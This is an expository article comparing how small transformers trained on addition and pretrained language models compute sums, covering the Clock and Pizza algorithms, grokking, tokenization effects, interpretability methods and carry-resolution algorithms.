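# How small transformers trained on addition compare with pretrained language models that add

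## Addition, transformers and the methods used to look inside them

A transformer is the type of neural network behind almost all current language models. Researchers train small transformers from random weights on only arithmetic, while large ones learn addition as they learn to predict general text. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who try to work out what computation a trained network carries out, have studied both kinds. Addition suits their work because the answers are easy to check and the hard cases are familiar from school.

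So far, researchers have explained addition more fully in small transformers than in pretrained language models. In *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers*, Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024) trained 46 small networks, most with two or three layers and about 10 million parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets). Of these, 29 got fewer than ten answers wrong in a million. The addition algorithm they recovered from the accurate networks is exact and can be written in a few lines. In *Modular Arithmetic*, Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025) tested Llama 3 8B, a Meta language model with some 800 times as many parameters, on three-digit sums that needed no carrying. It answered all of them correctly, but the researchers say there is still no unified account of how such models add.

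Biologists study fruit flies partly to learn about other animals. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a review of the field, Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) discuss small networks as "model organisms" in the same sense. They also warn that methods developed on toy models may not carry over to the systems people care about. Quirke and colleagues do not claim that their algorithm carries over to those systems.

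### A sum on its way through a transformer

A transformer works on tokens, units of text such as a word, a digit or a whole number. Take the prompt "Put together 15 and 93. Answer:", an example from Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*. They worked with GPT-2-XL, an OpenAI language model with 48 layers and 1.5 billion parameters. In its vocabulary 15 and 93 are one token each, and so is the answer, 108. An embedding table turns every token into a vector, a long list of numbers. From there on each token position has its own running vector, the residual stream, and every layer changes the stream only by adding to it:

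h(ℓ) = h(ℓ − 1) + Attn(ℓ) + MLP(ℓ)

Here h(ℓ) is the stream after layer ℓ, and the other two terms are the outputs of the layer's attention part and its MLP (multilayer perceptron) part. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel that does no processing itself; later layers read what earlier layers wrote to it. The attention part consists of several heads that run in parallel, each copying information from one token position to another. The MLP part works on each position separately. Each of its neurons responds to some pattern in the stream and adds its own vector in proportion to the response.

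This division of labour matters for addition because a transformer predicts the next token from the stream at the last position, which initially contains no information about 15 or 93. Attention heads have to move information about both numbers there before any layer can combine them. At the end, an unembedding matrix turns the final vector into a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and 108 scores highest if the model has added correctly.

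Stolfo, Belinkov and Sachan (2023), in *A Mechanistic Interpretation of Arithmetic Reasoning in Language Models*, traced how information flows through GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion parameters, when it does arithmetic. The parts that mattered were the first MLP layer at the positions of the two numbers, followed by attention in layers 11 to 18 and then the MLPs around layer 20, both at the last position. They found a similar flow in three other models. They identified the layers involved in producing a sum, but not how the MLPs get from 15 and 93 to 108.

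### How tokenization changes the task

Models split numbers into tokens in different ways, which changes what they have to learn. According to *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026), Google's PaLM, the early Llama models and Alibaba's Qwen models use one token per digit, while newer Llama versions and OpenAI's open models have a token for every number of one, two or three digits.

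Baeumel and colleagues use 347 + 231 to show how tokenization affects when a model has to compute each digit. Llama 3 has to produce the single token "578", so it must compute the hundreds, tens and units in one pass through its layers. Gemma 2, a Google model with a separate token for each digit, only has to produce "5" first and can compute the other two digits in later passes. When the researchers searched Gemma 2 9B for neurons tied to each column of the sum, just before the model gave its first digit, they found many for the hundreds, some for the tens in a few layers, and none for the units. Their sums contained no carries, though, so the search might have missed neurons that become active only when the units add up to 10 or more.

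Digit tokens make carrying difficult because a language model writes the answer from left to right. A person adds from right to left and works out each carry before needing it. In 555 + 448 = 1003, the first digit of the answer depends on a carry from the units column.

*IGC* (2025) reports that Llama 3.1 8B splits numbers too long for one token into groups of three digits, starting from the left. This can misalign the operands with the answer. In 7777 + 7777 = 15554, the operands become 777 and 7 and the answer becomes 155 and 54, so the second token holds the units in each operand but the tens and units in the answer. Singh and Strouse (2024), in *Tokenization counts*, found that splitting from the left leads to stereotyped errors that splitting from the right does not, and they point out that giving each digit its own token avoids the misalignment.

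Most interpretability work on pretrained models uses only numbers that fit in one token. GPT-2-XL has single tokens for all numbers up to 520, so Zhou and colleagues used operands of at most 260. Stolfo and colleagues normally used numbers up to 300. Much of what researchers know about how pretrained models add therefore concerns sums of up to three digits, while Quirke and colleagues trained their networks on numbers of 5 to 15 digits.

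### Carries, residues and circles

A column in an addition always produces a carry when its digits add up to 10 or more, and never when they add up to 8 or less. If they add up to 9, the column produces a carry exactly when it receives one from the right. In 555 + 448, the units add up to 13 and the other two columns to 9 each, so the carry from the units passes through every column to its left. This is a carry cascade, and the algorithm in Quirke and colleagues' networks is largely a way of resolving cascades from left to right.

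A model can add without carrying from column to column by combining a rough estimate of the sum with the sum's residue. The residue of a number mod n is the remainder after division by n, so 108 has residue 8 mod 10, 3 mod 5 and 0 mod 2. Residues add directly, so the sum of 15 and 93 must end in 8 because their last digits are 5 and 3. If one part of the model narrows the sum to between 104 and 113, and another part gives the residue 8 mod 10, only 108 fits.

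Residues modulo 10 can be drawn as ten marks on a clock face, 36 degrees apart, with 0 at the top. The number 10 lands on 0 and 11 lands on 1, so a number's position depends only on its last digit. For example, 15 sits at 180 degrees and 93 at 108 degrees. The angles add up to 288 degrees, which is the mark for 8, the last digit of 15 + 93. The circle's period, the distance after which positions repeat, is 10, and a number n has coordinates cos(2πn/10) and sin(2πn/10). An ordinary clock has period 12, so a three-hour meeting that starts at 10 ends at 1, an example used in *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023).

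A Fourier feature is a direction or plane in a model's activations (the vectors that pass through it) whose value rises and falls at a fixed period as a number increases. The name comes from Fourier analysis, which splits any sequence of values into waves. Zhou and colleagues applied this analysis to the scores that individual layers of GPT-2-XL assign to the range of numbers it represents as single tokens. Their k-th wave has period 520/k, so wave 52 has period 10 and wave 260 has period 2.

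Waves with long periods can carry a number's magnitude, and waves with short periods can carry its residue. For example, a wave of period 520 that peaks at 108 is less than a hundredth of one percent lower at 107, which is too small a difference to tell the two numbers apart, but it is well below zero at 300. A wave of period 10 with the same peak drops by 19 percent between 108 and 107. A wave of period 2 drops from peak to trough over the same step, but it has the same value at 108 and 300.

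### The methods and their blind spots

The crudest way to test a component is ablation, which means removing its output or replacing it with an average and seeing what fails. If the model then gets sums wrong, it was relying on the component, but correct sums show little because another component may do the same job. Quirke and colleagues met this problem in a network that adds and subtracts. A group of attention heads delivered the borrow, subtraction's counterpart of the carry. Swapping the activity of any single head did almost nothing, but swapping the whole group's flipped the answer digit every time. These heads were missing from the circuit map the researchers had built by ablation.

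Activation patching means copying an internal state from one run of a model into another. Baeumel and colleagues took the neurons they had linked to the units digit and copied their activity from a run on 261 + 512 = 773 into a run on 347 + 231 = 578. If those neurons control the units digit, the answer should become 573. In Llama 3 8B, such swaps changed the answer as predicted in about half the cases.

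The choice of prompts determines what patching can show. Stolfo and colleagues first used pairs of questions with different answers, then pairs with the same answer, such as 25 + 7 and 14 + 18. The MLPs around layer 20 had a large effect when the answers differed and a much smaller one when they matched, which links these MLPs to the result of the sum. Attention had its largest effect in much the same layers for both kinds of pair, as expected if the heads carry the operands.

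Even a clean patching result holds only for the prompts tested. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends combining patching with ablation, new families of prompts, and control patches of unrelated states. A transplanted state may also never arise when the model runs normally, or it may work through a normally dormant pathway. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) reviews both problems, and researchers disagree about how common dormant pathways are in practice.

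Path patching limits the swap to the connection between two components. It can show that one component passes information to the other, whereas ordinary patching would show only that both matter. Like ordinary patching, it can put the model in unnatural states. Each test also normally requires a run of the model, so checking every connection in a large model is impractical.

A linear probe is a simple classifier or regression trained to predict some property from a model's activations. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) reports that probes recover the last digit of a number almost perfectly from the embeddings of the smallest GPT-2 but do no better than chance on its residue mod 3 or mod 7. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information but not that the model uses it, so Sharkey and colleagues recommend probes only as a source of hypotheses.

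The logit lens applies the unembedding matrix to the residual stream partway through the model to show which token the model would favour if it stopped there. Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2026), in *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs*, used it on GPT-NeoX-20B, a language model with 20 billion parameters. For the larger sums, the correct answer began to climb around layers 35 to 40 and rose sharply in the last layer, the 44th. The operands appeared earlier, after attention layers, but in 64 percent of cases only one of them appeared as the top candidate. The model needs both operands to add, so the missing one was presumably present in a form that the lens cannot decode until a later layer converts it.

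### Why a difference between models is hard to explain

If these methods reveal different mechanisms in a toy model and a pretrained one, size is not necessarily the cause, because the two models also differ in many other ways.

Quirke and colleagues trained their networks only on addition and subtraction, with a vocabulary of the ten digits and a handful of arithmetic symbols. They used new sums at every training step and altered 60 percent of them to make cascades and other hard cases more common. GPT-2-XL has about 150 times as many parameters. It also has single tokens for multi-digit numbers, was trained on general web text with little arithmetic, and uses the same layers for every other use of English. Toy models also differ from one another. Zhong and colleagues' networks learned addition mod 59, with one token for each number from 0 to 58, and never had to carry.

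In 2024 Singh and Strouse described the "gold experiment" for one of these factors, tokenization, as training the same architecture on the same data and changing only how it tokenizes numbers. Even this would not fully isolate tokenization, because three-digit tokens fit more text into the same number of tokens. If both models train on equally many tokens, the model that uses them trains on more text. *Convergent Evolution* has since compared two tokenizers on six-digit addition.

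### Three levels of agreement

Two models that add can match in how they represent numbers, in the algorithm they run on those representations, and in which components run it. A match in one of these respects does not guarantee a match in another.

Zhong and colleagues trained two kinds of one-layer network on the same modular sums, and both typically arranged the numbers on circles. The network with ordinary attention added the angles, while a variant with fixed attention averaged the two points and worked from the midpoint. The networks therefore shared a representation but used different algorithms, although that conclusion depends on how finely one describes an algorithm. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that both procedures are versions of an approximate Chinese remainder theorem, the rule that recovers a number from its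 residues for several divisors.

Quirke and colleagues found the opposite combination. All their accurate addition networks used the same algorithm, but the heads that carried it out differed between networks. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared 16 full-size language models, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, on 800 reasoning problems and found that their representations were most alike on the problems where reasoning failed. Similar number representations in two models are therefore weak evidence that the models add in the same way.

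Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, asks what justifies extending a finding from one model to another, and proposes five ways in which two mechanisms may correspond. They may do the same job (functional), appear at the same point in training (developmental), sit in the same place (positional), connect to other components in the same way (relational), or occupy the same region of weight or activation space (configurational). Trott treats the functional match as the minimum and the others as further support.

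To test the scheme, Trott tracked attention heads that look back at the immediately preceding token in Pythia, a family of language models released with checkpoints from throughout training. He used models of four sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters, with nine random starting points for each size. The heads appeared at nearly the same time in all the models, after roughly 2 billion tokens of text, and slightly earlier in the larger ones. Their location varied much more. In the smallest model, they formed in layer 3 for some starting points and in layer 4 for others. This was an easy test, since all the models came from one family and trained on the same data. Trott also identified the heads only by where they attend and did not test what they contribute.

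Any two models that add correctly do the same job overall, so the functional standard is informative only when applied to their parts, such as a head that detects whether a column sums to 10 or more, or a neuron that responds to the sum mod 5. Trott defines a model instance by its architecture, starting weights and training data. A small transformer trained on addition shares none of these with Llama 3, so there is little reason to expect their mechanisms to be in the same layers or to appear at the same point in training. They are more likely to agree in how they represent numbers and which algorithm they use.

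## A one-layer transformer trained on modular addition

The most closely studied toy model of addition is a one-layer transformer that adds two numbers mod 113. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) concluded from its weights that it turns each number into an angle and adds the angles. Zhong and colleagues later named this procedure the Clock algorithm. Researchers still dispute one step of that account.

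### The task and the delayed jump

The network reads three tokens (a, b and an equals sign) and predicts (a + b) mod 113 at the equals sign. Each number from 0 to 112 has its own token. Nothing in the input shows that 21 comes after 20, so the network has to learn the order of the numbers from the sums. It has four attention heads, 512 MLP neurons and a 128-dimensional residual stream, with fewer than 250,000 parameters in total.

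There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible sums. Nanda and colleagues trained the network on 30 percent of them, about 3,830, and tested it on the rest. Training ran for 40,000 epochs, or passes through the training sums. They applied weight decay, which shrinks every weight a little at each step, so a weight stays large only if it keeps reducing the error.

The network soon answered all the training sums correctly but did badly on unseen sums, which means it had memorized its answers. Its accuracy on unseen sums rose to nearly 100 percent only after about 10,000 epochs. This delayed jump from memorizing to generalizing is called grokking. Power and colleagues first reported it in 2022, in two-layer transformers trained on several small algorithmic tasks.

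### Addition by angles

The Clock algorithm places the numbers on several circles at once, one for each frequency k. At frequency k, the numbers from 0 to 112 go around the circle k times, so a number n sits at the angle wn, where w = 2πk/113. The embedding table stores the coordinates of that point:

a → cos(wa), sin(wa)
b → cos(wb), sin(wb)

The attention and MLP parts then combine these into the coordinates of the sum, which takes multiplication:

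cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)·cos(wb) − sin(wa)·sin(wb)
sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)·cos(wb) + cos(wa)·sin(wb)

Finally, the output weights compare this point with the position of every candidate answer c:

cos(w(a + b))·cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))·sin(wc) = cos(w(a + b − c))

The result is the contribution of frequency k to the logit for c. It reaches its maximum of 1 when c equals a + b or differs from it by a multiple of 113, so the network needs no separate step to subtract 113 from sums of 113 or more.

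For example, 100 + 20 = 120, which is 7 mod 113. At k = 1, the number 100 is at 318.6 degrees and 20 is at 63.7 degrees. The angles add up to 382.3 degrees, which is 22.3 degrees past a full turn. This is the angle for 7, so the right answer scores 1. But 8 is only 3.2 degrees further on and scores 0.998, so a little noise in the network could make 8 score higher than 7. At k = 30, neighbouring numbers are 96 degrees apart, and 8 scores about −0.10.

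Higher frequencies give nearly equal scores to other pairs of numbers. At k = 14, eight steps along the number line make almost one full turn, so 15 lands next to 7 and scores 0.998. The network tells such pairs apart by adding the scores from several frequencies. The network that Nanda and colleagues analysed in most detail used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. With equal weights, which only roughly match the network's own, the scores for 100 + 20 are as follows.

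| Frequency k | Answer 7 (correct) | Answer 8 | Answer 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1 | 0.71 | 0.998 |
| 35 | 1 | −0.37 | −0.99 |
| 41 | 1 | −0.65 | 0.82 |
| 42 | 1 | −0.69 | 0.99 |
| 52 | 1 | −0.97 | −0.42 |
| Sum | 5 | −1.97 | 1.40 |

### Evidence for the Clock, and the step it leaves open

Nanda and colleagues first applied Fourier analysis to the weights. The embedding table had noticeable strength at only six of the 56 possible frequencies, whereas an arbitrary arrangement of the numbers would spread over all of them. Later parts of the network used five of the six. Ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each of the five, reproduced the map from the MLP neurons to the logits with an error of less than 0.55 percent. Along each of these directions, the cosine or sine of w(a + b) explained 93 to 98 percent of the variance in the neurons' activity.

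Ablation showed that the network depends on these waves. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the logits considerably raised the test loss, a measure of error. Removing everything except the five lowered the loss by 70 percent, so the rest was only noise. When the researchers removed the ten directions from the MLP's output, the loss rose from 0.00000024 to 5.27, worse than random guessing. They repeated the main tests on four networks with other random starting weights and found the same algorithm each time, though with different frequencies, and three or four of them instead of five.

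Li (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Binary and Ternary Transformers*, restricted most of the weights to −1 and +1, hoping the network would learn a discrete algorithm that was easier to interpret. The network still grokked and relied on a few frequencies, but with more noise than a network with unrestricted weights. Li could not establish exactly which algorithm it used.

The least certain step in the Clock account is the multiplication. Nanda and colleagues thought attention the natural place for it, because a head multiplies the information it copies by an attention weight, and both can depend on the inputs. They found that each head's weight on a was close to 0.5 plus a wave in a minus the same wave in b. In simplified form, a head with weight 0.5 + α(cos(wa) − cos(wb)) on a and the remainder on b, copying the cosine of each, outputs

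½(cos(wa) + cos(wb)) + α(cos(wa) − cos(wb))²

The square contains the product cos(wa)·cos(wb) that the algorithm needs. But only two of the four heads worked this way, at frequencies 35 and 52. The other two cancelled each other's waves and only amplified the embeddings. The products at frequencies 14, 41 and 42 presumably came from the MLP.

Most of the MLP neurons, 433 of 512, behaved like products of waves at a single frequency. It remained unclear how they did this, since a ReLU neuron only adds up its inputs and replaces a negative total with zero. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) point out in *Modular addition without black-boxes* that the analysis had described the MLP's inputs and outputs but not how the MLP turns one into the other.

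### What happens before the jump

Once Nanda and colleagues knew the five frequencies, they could look for them earlier in training. They measured how well the network did with only these frequencies, and how much worse it did on the training sums without them.

For the first 1,400 epochs, the network memorized the training sums and did not use the frequencies. Over the next 8,000, its performance on both training and test sums hardly changed, but removing the five frequencies did more and more damage as the Clock gradually replaced the memorized answers. Test accuracy jumped only after the circuit was in place, between about epochs 9,400 and 14,000, as weight decay removed what was left of the memorization.

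Weight decay favours the Clock because the Clock fits the training sums with smaller weights than memorization does. Networks trained without weight decay or a similar constraint did not grok, and with enough training sums the delay before generalization disappeared. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, describes grokking as a competition between two circuits of different efficiency, one that memorizes and one that generalizes. This explanation also predicted new effects, which experiments then confirmed. According to *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026), weight decay acts as a threshold that determines whether the Fourier structure forms.

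Chance largely determines which frequencies a network ends up with. In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied a simpler network without attention that added mod 23. Each of its neurons began with a random mixture of frequencies. They proved that the frequency with the largest initial strength and the best match between the neuron's input and output weights grows fastest and comes to dominate the neuron. This would explain why Nanda and colleagues found different frequencies in each network.

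### The Pizza algorithm

In Zhong and colleagues' variant, the attention weights are fixed, so the heads cannot multiply. The network still learned its task perfectly.

Its method, the Pizza algorithm, starts from the midpoint of the two points. In the earlier example of 100 + 20 mod 113 at k = 1, the points are at 318.6 and 63.7 degrees, and their midpoint is at 11.15 degrees. Doubling this angle gives 22.3 degrees, the position of 7. For some other pairs of numbers, the midpoint is on the opposite side of the centre, half a turn away, but doubling the angle turns that half turn into a full turn, so the result is still correct.

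Doubling an angle requires no multiplication of one input by the other. The difference |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t, and two ReLU neurons can compute an absolute value between them. The score for a candidate answer c is then

|cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

The first factor is the midpoint's distance from the centre, which depends on how far apart a and b are, and the second is the Clock's score. For 100 + 20, the distance is 0.61. For 100 + 43, the two points are almost opposite each other, so the midpoint is almost at the centre and the right answer, 30, scores only 0.014. Using several circles mostly makes up for this, because two numbers that are opposite on one circle are usually closer on another. In the network that Zhong and colleagues examined, one circle alone gave 33 percent accuracy and three gave 91 percent. A network with ordinary attention reached 100 percent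 with three circles.

To tell the algorithms apart automatically, Zhong and colleagues measured how much the score of the right answer depends on the distance between a and b. The measure is 0 when the score depends only on that distance and near 1 when the distance hardly matters. It was 0.17 for the network with fixed attention and 0.85 for the one with ordinary attention. They also measured how similarly small changes to the two embeddings affect the logits, since the Pizza algorithm implies that the effects are the same. The similarity was 99 percent with fixed attention and 33 percent with ordinary attention.

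They then blended fixed and ordinary attention in varying proportions. One-layer networks switched sharply from the Pizza algorithm to the Clock algorithm as the share of ordinary attention increased. The switch came later in wider networks, and at a width of 1,024 the researchers found Pizza even with fully ordinary attention. They attribute this to extra width making the MLP more capable but doing less for attention, whose weights remain single numbers.

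Many of the networks that Zhong and colleagues trained used neither algorithm. Among networks that learned the task perfectly, only 34 percent of those with one layer and 6 to 12 percent of those with two to four layers met a strict test for circular embeddings. Some of the others arranged the numbers along a line or a looping three-dimensional curve. The researchers did not determine how these networks add.

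Yip and colleagues later explained how the MLP doubles the angle in networks with fixed attention. Each neuron has a characteristic phase φ, a position on the circle at which it starts. It responds with ReLU(cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ)), leaving aside the distance factor, and adds to the logit of each answer c in proportion to cos(wc + 2φ). The phases are spread almost evenly around the circle, so the sum over all neurons approximates an integral:

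∫ ReLU(cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ)) · cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(w(a + b − c))

Each neuron contributes one thin rectangle to the estimate of the area under the curve. In the network they analysed most closely, the approximation was off by only 3 to 5 percent. He et al. found the same doubled phase in their networks without attention, and describe the result as a majority vote in which individual neurons' errors cancel.

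This also makes the Clock and the Pizza harder to tell apart. When Zhong and colleagues isolated a single circle, the Pizza formula explained 99 percent of the variation in the logits and the Clock formula 75 percent. For a whole network of the same design, Yip and colleagues found that the Clock formula explained 98 percent and the Pizza formula 86 percent. They attributed the Clock formula's better fit to weaker waves at twice each main frequency, which help most when a and b lie opposite each other on the circle. A network can therefore average its inputs as the Pizza does and still produce nearly the same logits as the Clock.

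### Two arguments for a common algorithm

Two 2025 papers by overlapping groups of researchers dispute that there are two algorithms. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* fitted waves to individual neurons in transformers and plain MLPs with one to four layers. In the first MLP layer, the input to nearly every neuron was the sum of a wave in a and a wave in b, whether attention was fixed or ordinary. Waves in a + b appeared only in later layers of the transformers. Over a wide range of training settings, replacing the neurons with the fitted waves did not reduce accuracy.

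They interpret each frequency as an approximate residue, which is why they refer to an approximate Chinese remainder theorem. Under the exact theorem, 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 that has residues of 3 mod 7 and 10 mod 13. This cannot work directly for 113, which is prime and so has no smaller factors to use in place of 7 and 13. But a neuron at frequency 14 responds to answers that are neighbours on its circle, and these are 8 apart on the number line. A neuron that responds to 7 will also respond to 15 and, more weakly, to 23. At frequency 35 the neighbours are 42 apart, so 7 is grouped with 49 and 78. Each frequency narrows the answer to such a group, and after a few frequencies only the right answer belongs to every group.

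The theory predicts that the number of frequencies grows with the logarithm of the modulus, and the researchers found this for both prime and composite moduli. It also predicts that networks prefer exact residues where these exist. For addition mod 66, for example, a wave at frequency 11 repeats every six numbers and so gives the residue mod 6. Networks of every type favoured frequencies that divide the modulus. The theory's weakness as a reply to Zhong and colleagues is that it describes how a network narrows down the answer but not how it combines a with b, which is where Clock and Pizza differ.

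Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues addressed that question in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations* (December 2025). The inputs to the MLP neurons at one frequency would form a circle, with one point for each sum, if attention added the angles, but would fill a disc if it averaged the points. The researchers found a disc in both the Clock and Pizza networks that Zhong and colleagues had released, with two dimensions accounting for more than 99 percent of the variance.

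They then trained hundreds of networks and recorded which pair of numbers activated each neuron most strongly. With either kind of attention, a and b were equal or close in most of these pairs, as the Pizza implies. The distributions of these pairs for the two kinds of attention differed by 0.02 on a standard measure, while the distribution for a plain MLP that adds the embeddings differed from one by 0.10 and from the other by 0.12. They also counted the holes in each shape, which distinguishes discs from circles, and got nearly the same results for both kinds of attention in networks of one to three layers. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the Clock is possible in theory but "does not occur naturally in practice".

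That conclusion is convincing for the networks they studied, which all added mod 59, but less convincing for the network of Nanda and colleagues, where two heads did produce products of waves. It also concerns only what reaches the MLP, whereas Zhong and colleagues measured the logits. Later steps can remove the dependence on distance, as the secondary waves found by Yip and colleagues do. Despite the dispute, much of the original account still holds for the networks with circular embeddings. They use a few frequencies, and their logits peak where the angle of c matches that of a + b.

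### Predictions for pretrained models

If pretrained models add in the same way, their representations of numbers should contain circles. Later researchers reported a version of the Clock in GPT-J, Pythia and Llama. The toy networks are only moderate evidence for expecting circles, because many of the deeper ones solved the task without them. They also do not indicate which periods to expect, because their frequencies varied by chance and ordinary addition has no modulus. The toy networks never needed to represent magnitude, whereas a language model has to distinguish 108 from 8.

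A second prediction is that the circles should have only a few frequencies, and that removing these should ruin the model's addition while removing others should have little effect. A search could still miss these frequencies if it puts the numbers in the wrong order. For example, earlier work on modular multiplication found all frequencies in use. Nguyen (2026), in *The Discrete-Log Clock*, attributes this to how the numbers were ordered. The pattern becomes sparse when they are ordered by their discrete logarithms, which turn multiplication into addition.

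The most specific prediction is that a model should add angles in the modulus of the task. The toy network's circles close after 113 because it adds modulo 113. A language model asked which month comes five months after October should then rotate around a circle of twelve months and arrive directly at March. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) tested this prediction in Llama 3.1 8B. If attention combines the two numbers by averaging, as Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found, the rotation should become visible only in the MLP layers. The width of language models also suggests this, since wider toy networks kept to the Pizza algorithm for longer and Llama 3.1 8B is four times as wide as the widest of them.

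## Small transformers that add digit by digit and resolve carries

A network that adds ordinary numbers digit by digit has to carry, unlike one that adds mod 113. In *Understanding Addition In Transformers*, Quirke and Barez (2023) analyzed a one-layer transformer that handles most carries but fails on cascades, where one carry causes another. Networks with a second layer do better, and Quirke and colleagues worked out the algorithm they use to track a carry across the whole sum.

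### A one-layer network that sees three columns

The one-layer network has three attention heads. It reads two five-digit numbers, one digit per token, and writes a six-digit answer, as in 11111 + 22222 = 033333. Quirke and Barez trained it on about 1.8 million of the 10 billion possible sums, so memorization cannot explain its success on new ones.

During training, the error on each answer digit followed a separate curve as it fell, which suggested that the network works on the digits separately. The attention patterns also support this. From the equals sign onwards, each head attends to one column of the sum at a time and moves one column to the right with every answer digit. The heads are one column apart, so for any answer digit the network has information about that digit's column and the two to its right.

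For the thousands digit, one head supplies the sum of the two thousands digits, ignoring any carry. Another indicates whether the hundreds digits add up to 10 or more, exactly 9, or less than 9. A third indicates whether the tens column produces a carry. Ablation confirmed the role of the head that reads the digit's own column. On sums without carries, removing it raised the average loss from 0.05 to 3.7, while removing either of the others raised it only to 0.08.

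The MLP then has to combine ten possible digit sums, three possible states of the neighbouring column and two of the column beyond, which makes 60 combinations. Quirke and Barez suggest that the MLP stores the right digit for each combination, like a lookup table, but they did not test this.

Three columns are enough for 45 + 55 = 100, where the carry from the units passes through a single column that sums to 9. In 445 + 555 = 1000, the thousands digit depends on the units column, which is out of range, and the network fails. Quirke and colleagues later counted 12,621 errors in a million sums for a network of this design, an accuracy of about 99 percent. In 1.35 percent of five-digit sums with random digits, a carry has to pass through two or more columns in a row. If the test sums were random, this weakness could account for nearly all the errors.

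Quirke and colleagues illustrate the failure with 555 + 446, for which the one-layer network gives 0901 instead of 1001. The algorithm that Quirke and Barez described gives 0001, because it can pass a carry through one 9 and so gets the hundreds digit right. The measured error rate fits that algorithm better, since a network that could not pass a carry through even one 9 would get about 17 percent of random sums wrong.

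### Why the leading digit is the hard one

The problems 555 + 444 = 0999 and 555 + 445 = 1000 differ by only one digit in the question, yet every digit of the answer changes. The network outputs the leading digit right after the equals sign, so by then it must compute whether a carry reaches the front, which can depend on every column.

Passing the carry along one column at a time would take up to four steps in a five-digit sum, and a network with one or two layers can't perform that many at a single token position. Quirke and Barez found that the one-layer network also uses nothing it computes before the equals sign, although most of the columns have appeared in its input by then.

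Quirke and colleagues tried several remedies that kept the network to one layer. They gave it four or five heads. They made cascades more common in the training data, which sped up training but did not lower the final loss. They also replaced the equals sign with a longer marker to give the network more token positions to work in before the first answer digit. None of these remedies solved the problem, and neither did using two layers with two heads each. The smallest network that did much better had two layers with three heads each.

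### Addition with a three-valued carry

The algorithm in the larger networks starts by classifying every column on its own. For a column with digits a and b, it needs two values, which Quirke and colleagues call SA and ST:

SA = (a + b) mod 10

ST = 1 if a + b is 10 or more
ST = 0 if a + b is 8 or less
ST = uncertain if a + b is 9

SA is the digit the column would contribute if no carry arrived. ST is the carry the column sends to the left, and it stays uncertain when it depends on the carry from the right.

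A rule called TriAdd then turns each ST into a resolved carry, SV. If a column's ST is 0 or 1, its SV is the same. If its ST is uncertain, its SV is copied from the column to its right. No carry can enter the units column, so a sum of 9 there gives an SV of 0. The leading answer digit is the SV of the leftmost column, and each other answer digit is its column's SA plus the SV of the column to its right, mod 10.

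For 555 + 448, the values are as follows.

| | Hundreds | Tens | Units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 5 + 4 | 5 + 4 | 5 + 8 |
| SA | 9 | 9 | 3 |
| ST | uncertain | uncertain | 1 |
| SV | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The units add up to 13, so their carry is certainly 1. The tens column is uncertain, so its carry becomes 1 as well, and this makes the carry from the uncertain hundreds column 1. The leading digit is therefore 1. The hundreds and tens digits are both 0, because each column gives 9 + 1 = 10. The units digit is 3, so the answer is 1003. In 555 + 444, the carry from the units column counts as 0, so the carries from both uncertain columns become 0 and the answer is 0999.

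A network can compute SA and ST for all columns in any order, since neither depends on another column. It still has to combine the ST values, but these are much simpler than the digits they came from.

Engineers use the same idea in fast adding circuits. *Cross-layer Optimization for High Speed Adders* (2018) describes carry-lookahead, in which each binary column has one signal for generating a carry and another for passing one on. The circuit merges the signals of neighbouring columns into signals for whole groups, so a carry does not have to travel through the columns one by one. An ST of 1 corresponds to generating a carry, and an uncertain ST corresponds to passing one on.

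Quirke and colleagues arrived at this algorithm on their third attempt. They first assumed that the two-layer networks kept the one-layer network's separate signals for a carry and for a sum of 9. But computing the leading digit that way seemed to need more nodes than the networks had available for it. A node here is the computation that one attention head or one MLP layer does at one token position. They next guessed that the networks stored each column's full sum, from 0 to 18, but this also failed their tests.

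A plot of the relevant nodes' outputs, along the directions in which they varied most, gave a clue to the answer. The sums often fell into three clusters, depending on whether the column added up to 8 or less, 9, or 10 or more. The researchers also wrote the finished algorithm as a Python program, which made no errors in a million additions. This shows that the algorithm is correct, but the evidence that networks use it comes from experiments on the networks themselves.

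### Evidence from 46 networks

Quirke and colleagues trained 16 of their 46 networks only on addition, seven only on subtraction and 23 on both. Each network handled numbers of one fixed length.

The standard of fewer than ten errors in a million applied to each operation separately. Thirteen addition networks, 14 mixed networks and two subtraction networks met it. The addition networks for up to 13 digits passed, except the one-layer network. The 14-digit network made 199 errors, and the 15-digit network just missed the standard with ten. Nine of the 13 addition networks that passed made no errors, which is still compatible with a true rate of up to 3.7 errors per million.

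The researchers then searched the networks for nodes that carry out the steps the algorithm requires. A node that computes ST for the tens column, for example, should attend to the two tens digits, affect the answer digits further left, and produce a recognizable pattern of outputs. They found the same basic structure in all 27 accurate networks that can add. But they looked only for parts the algorithm requires, so they could have missed other mechanisms working alongside them. *Carrying over Algorithm in Transformers* (Kruthoff, 2024) describes a similar separation of digit sums from carries in two-layer networks of another type.

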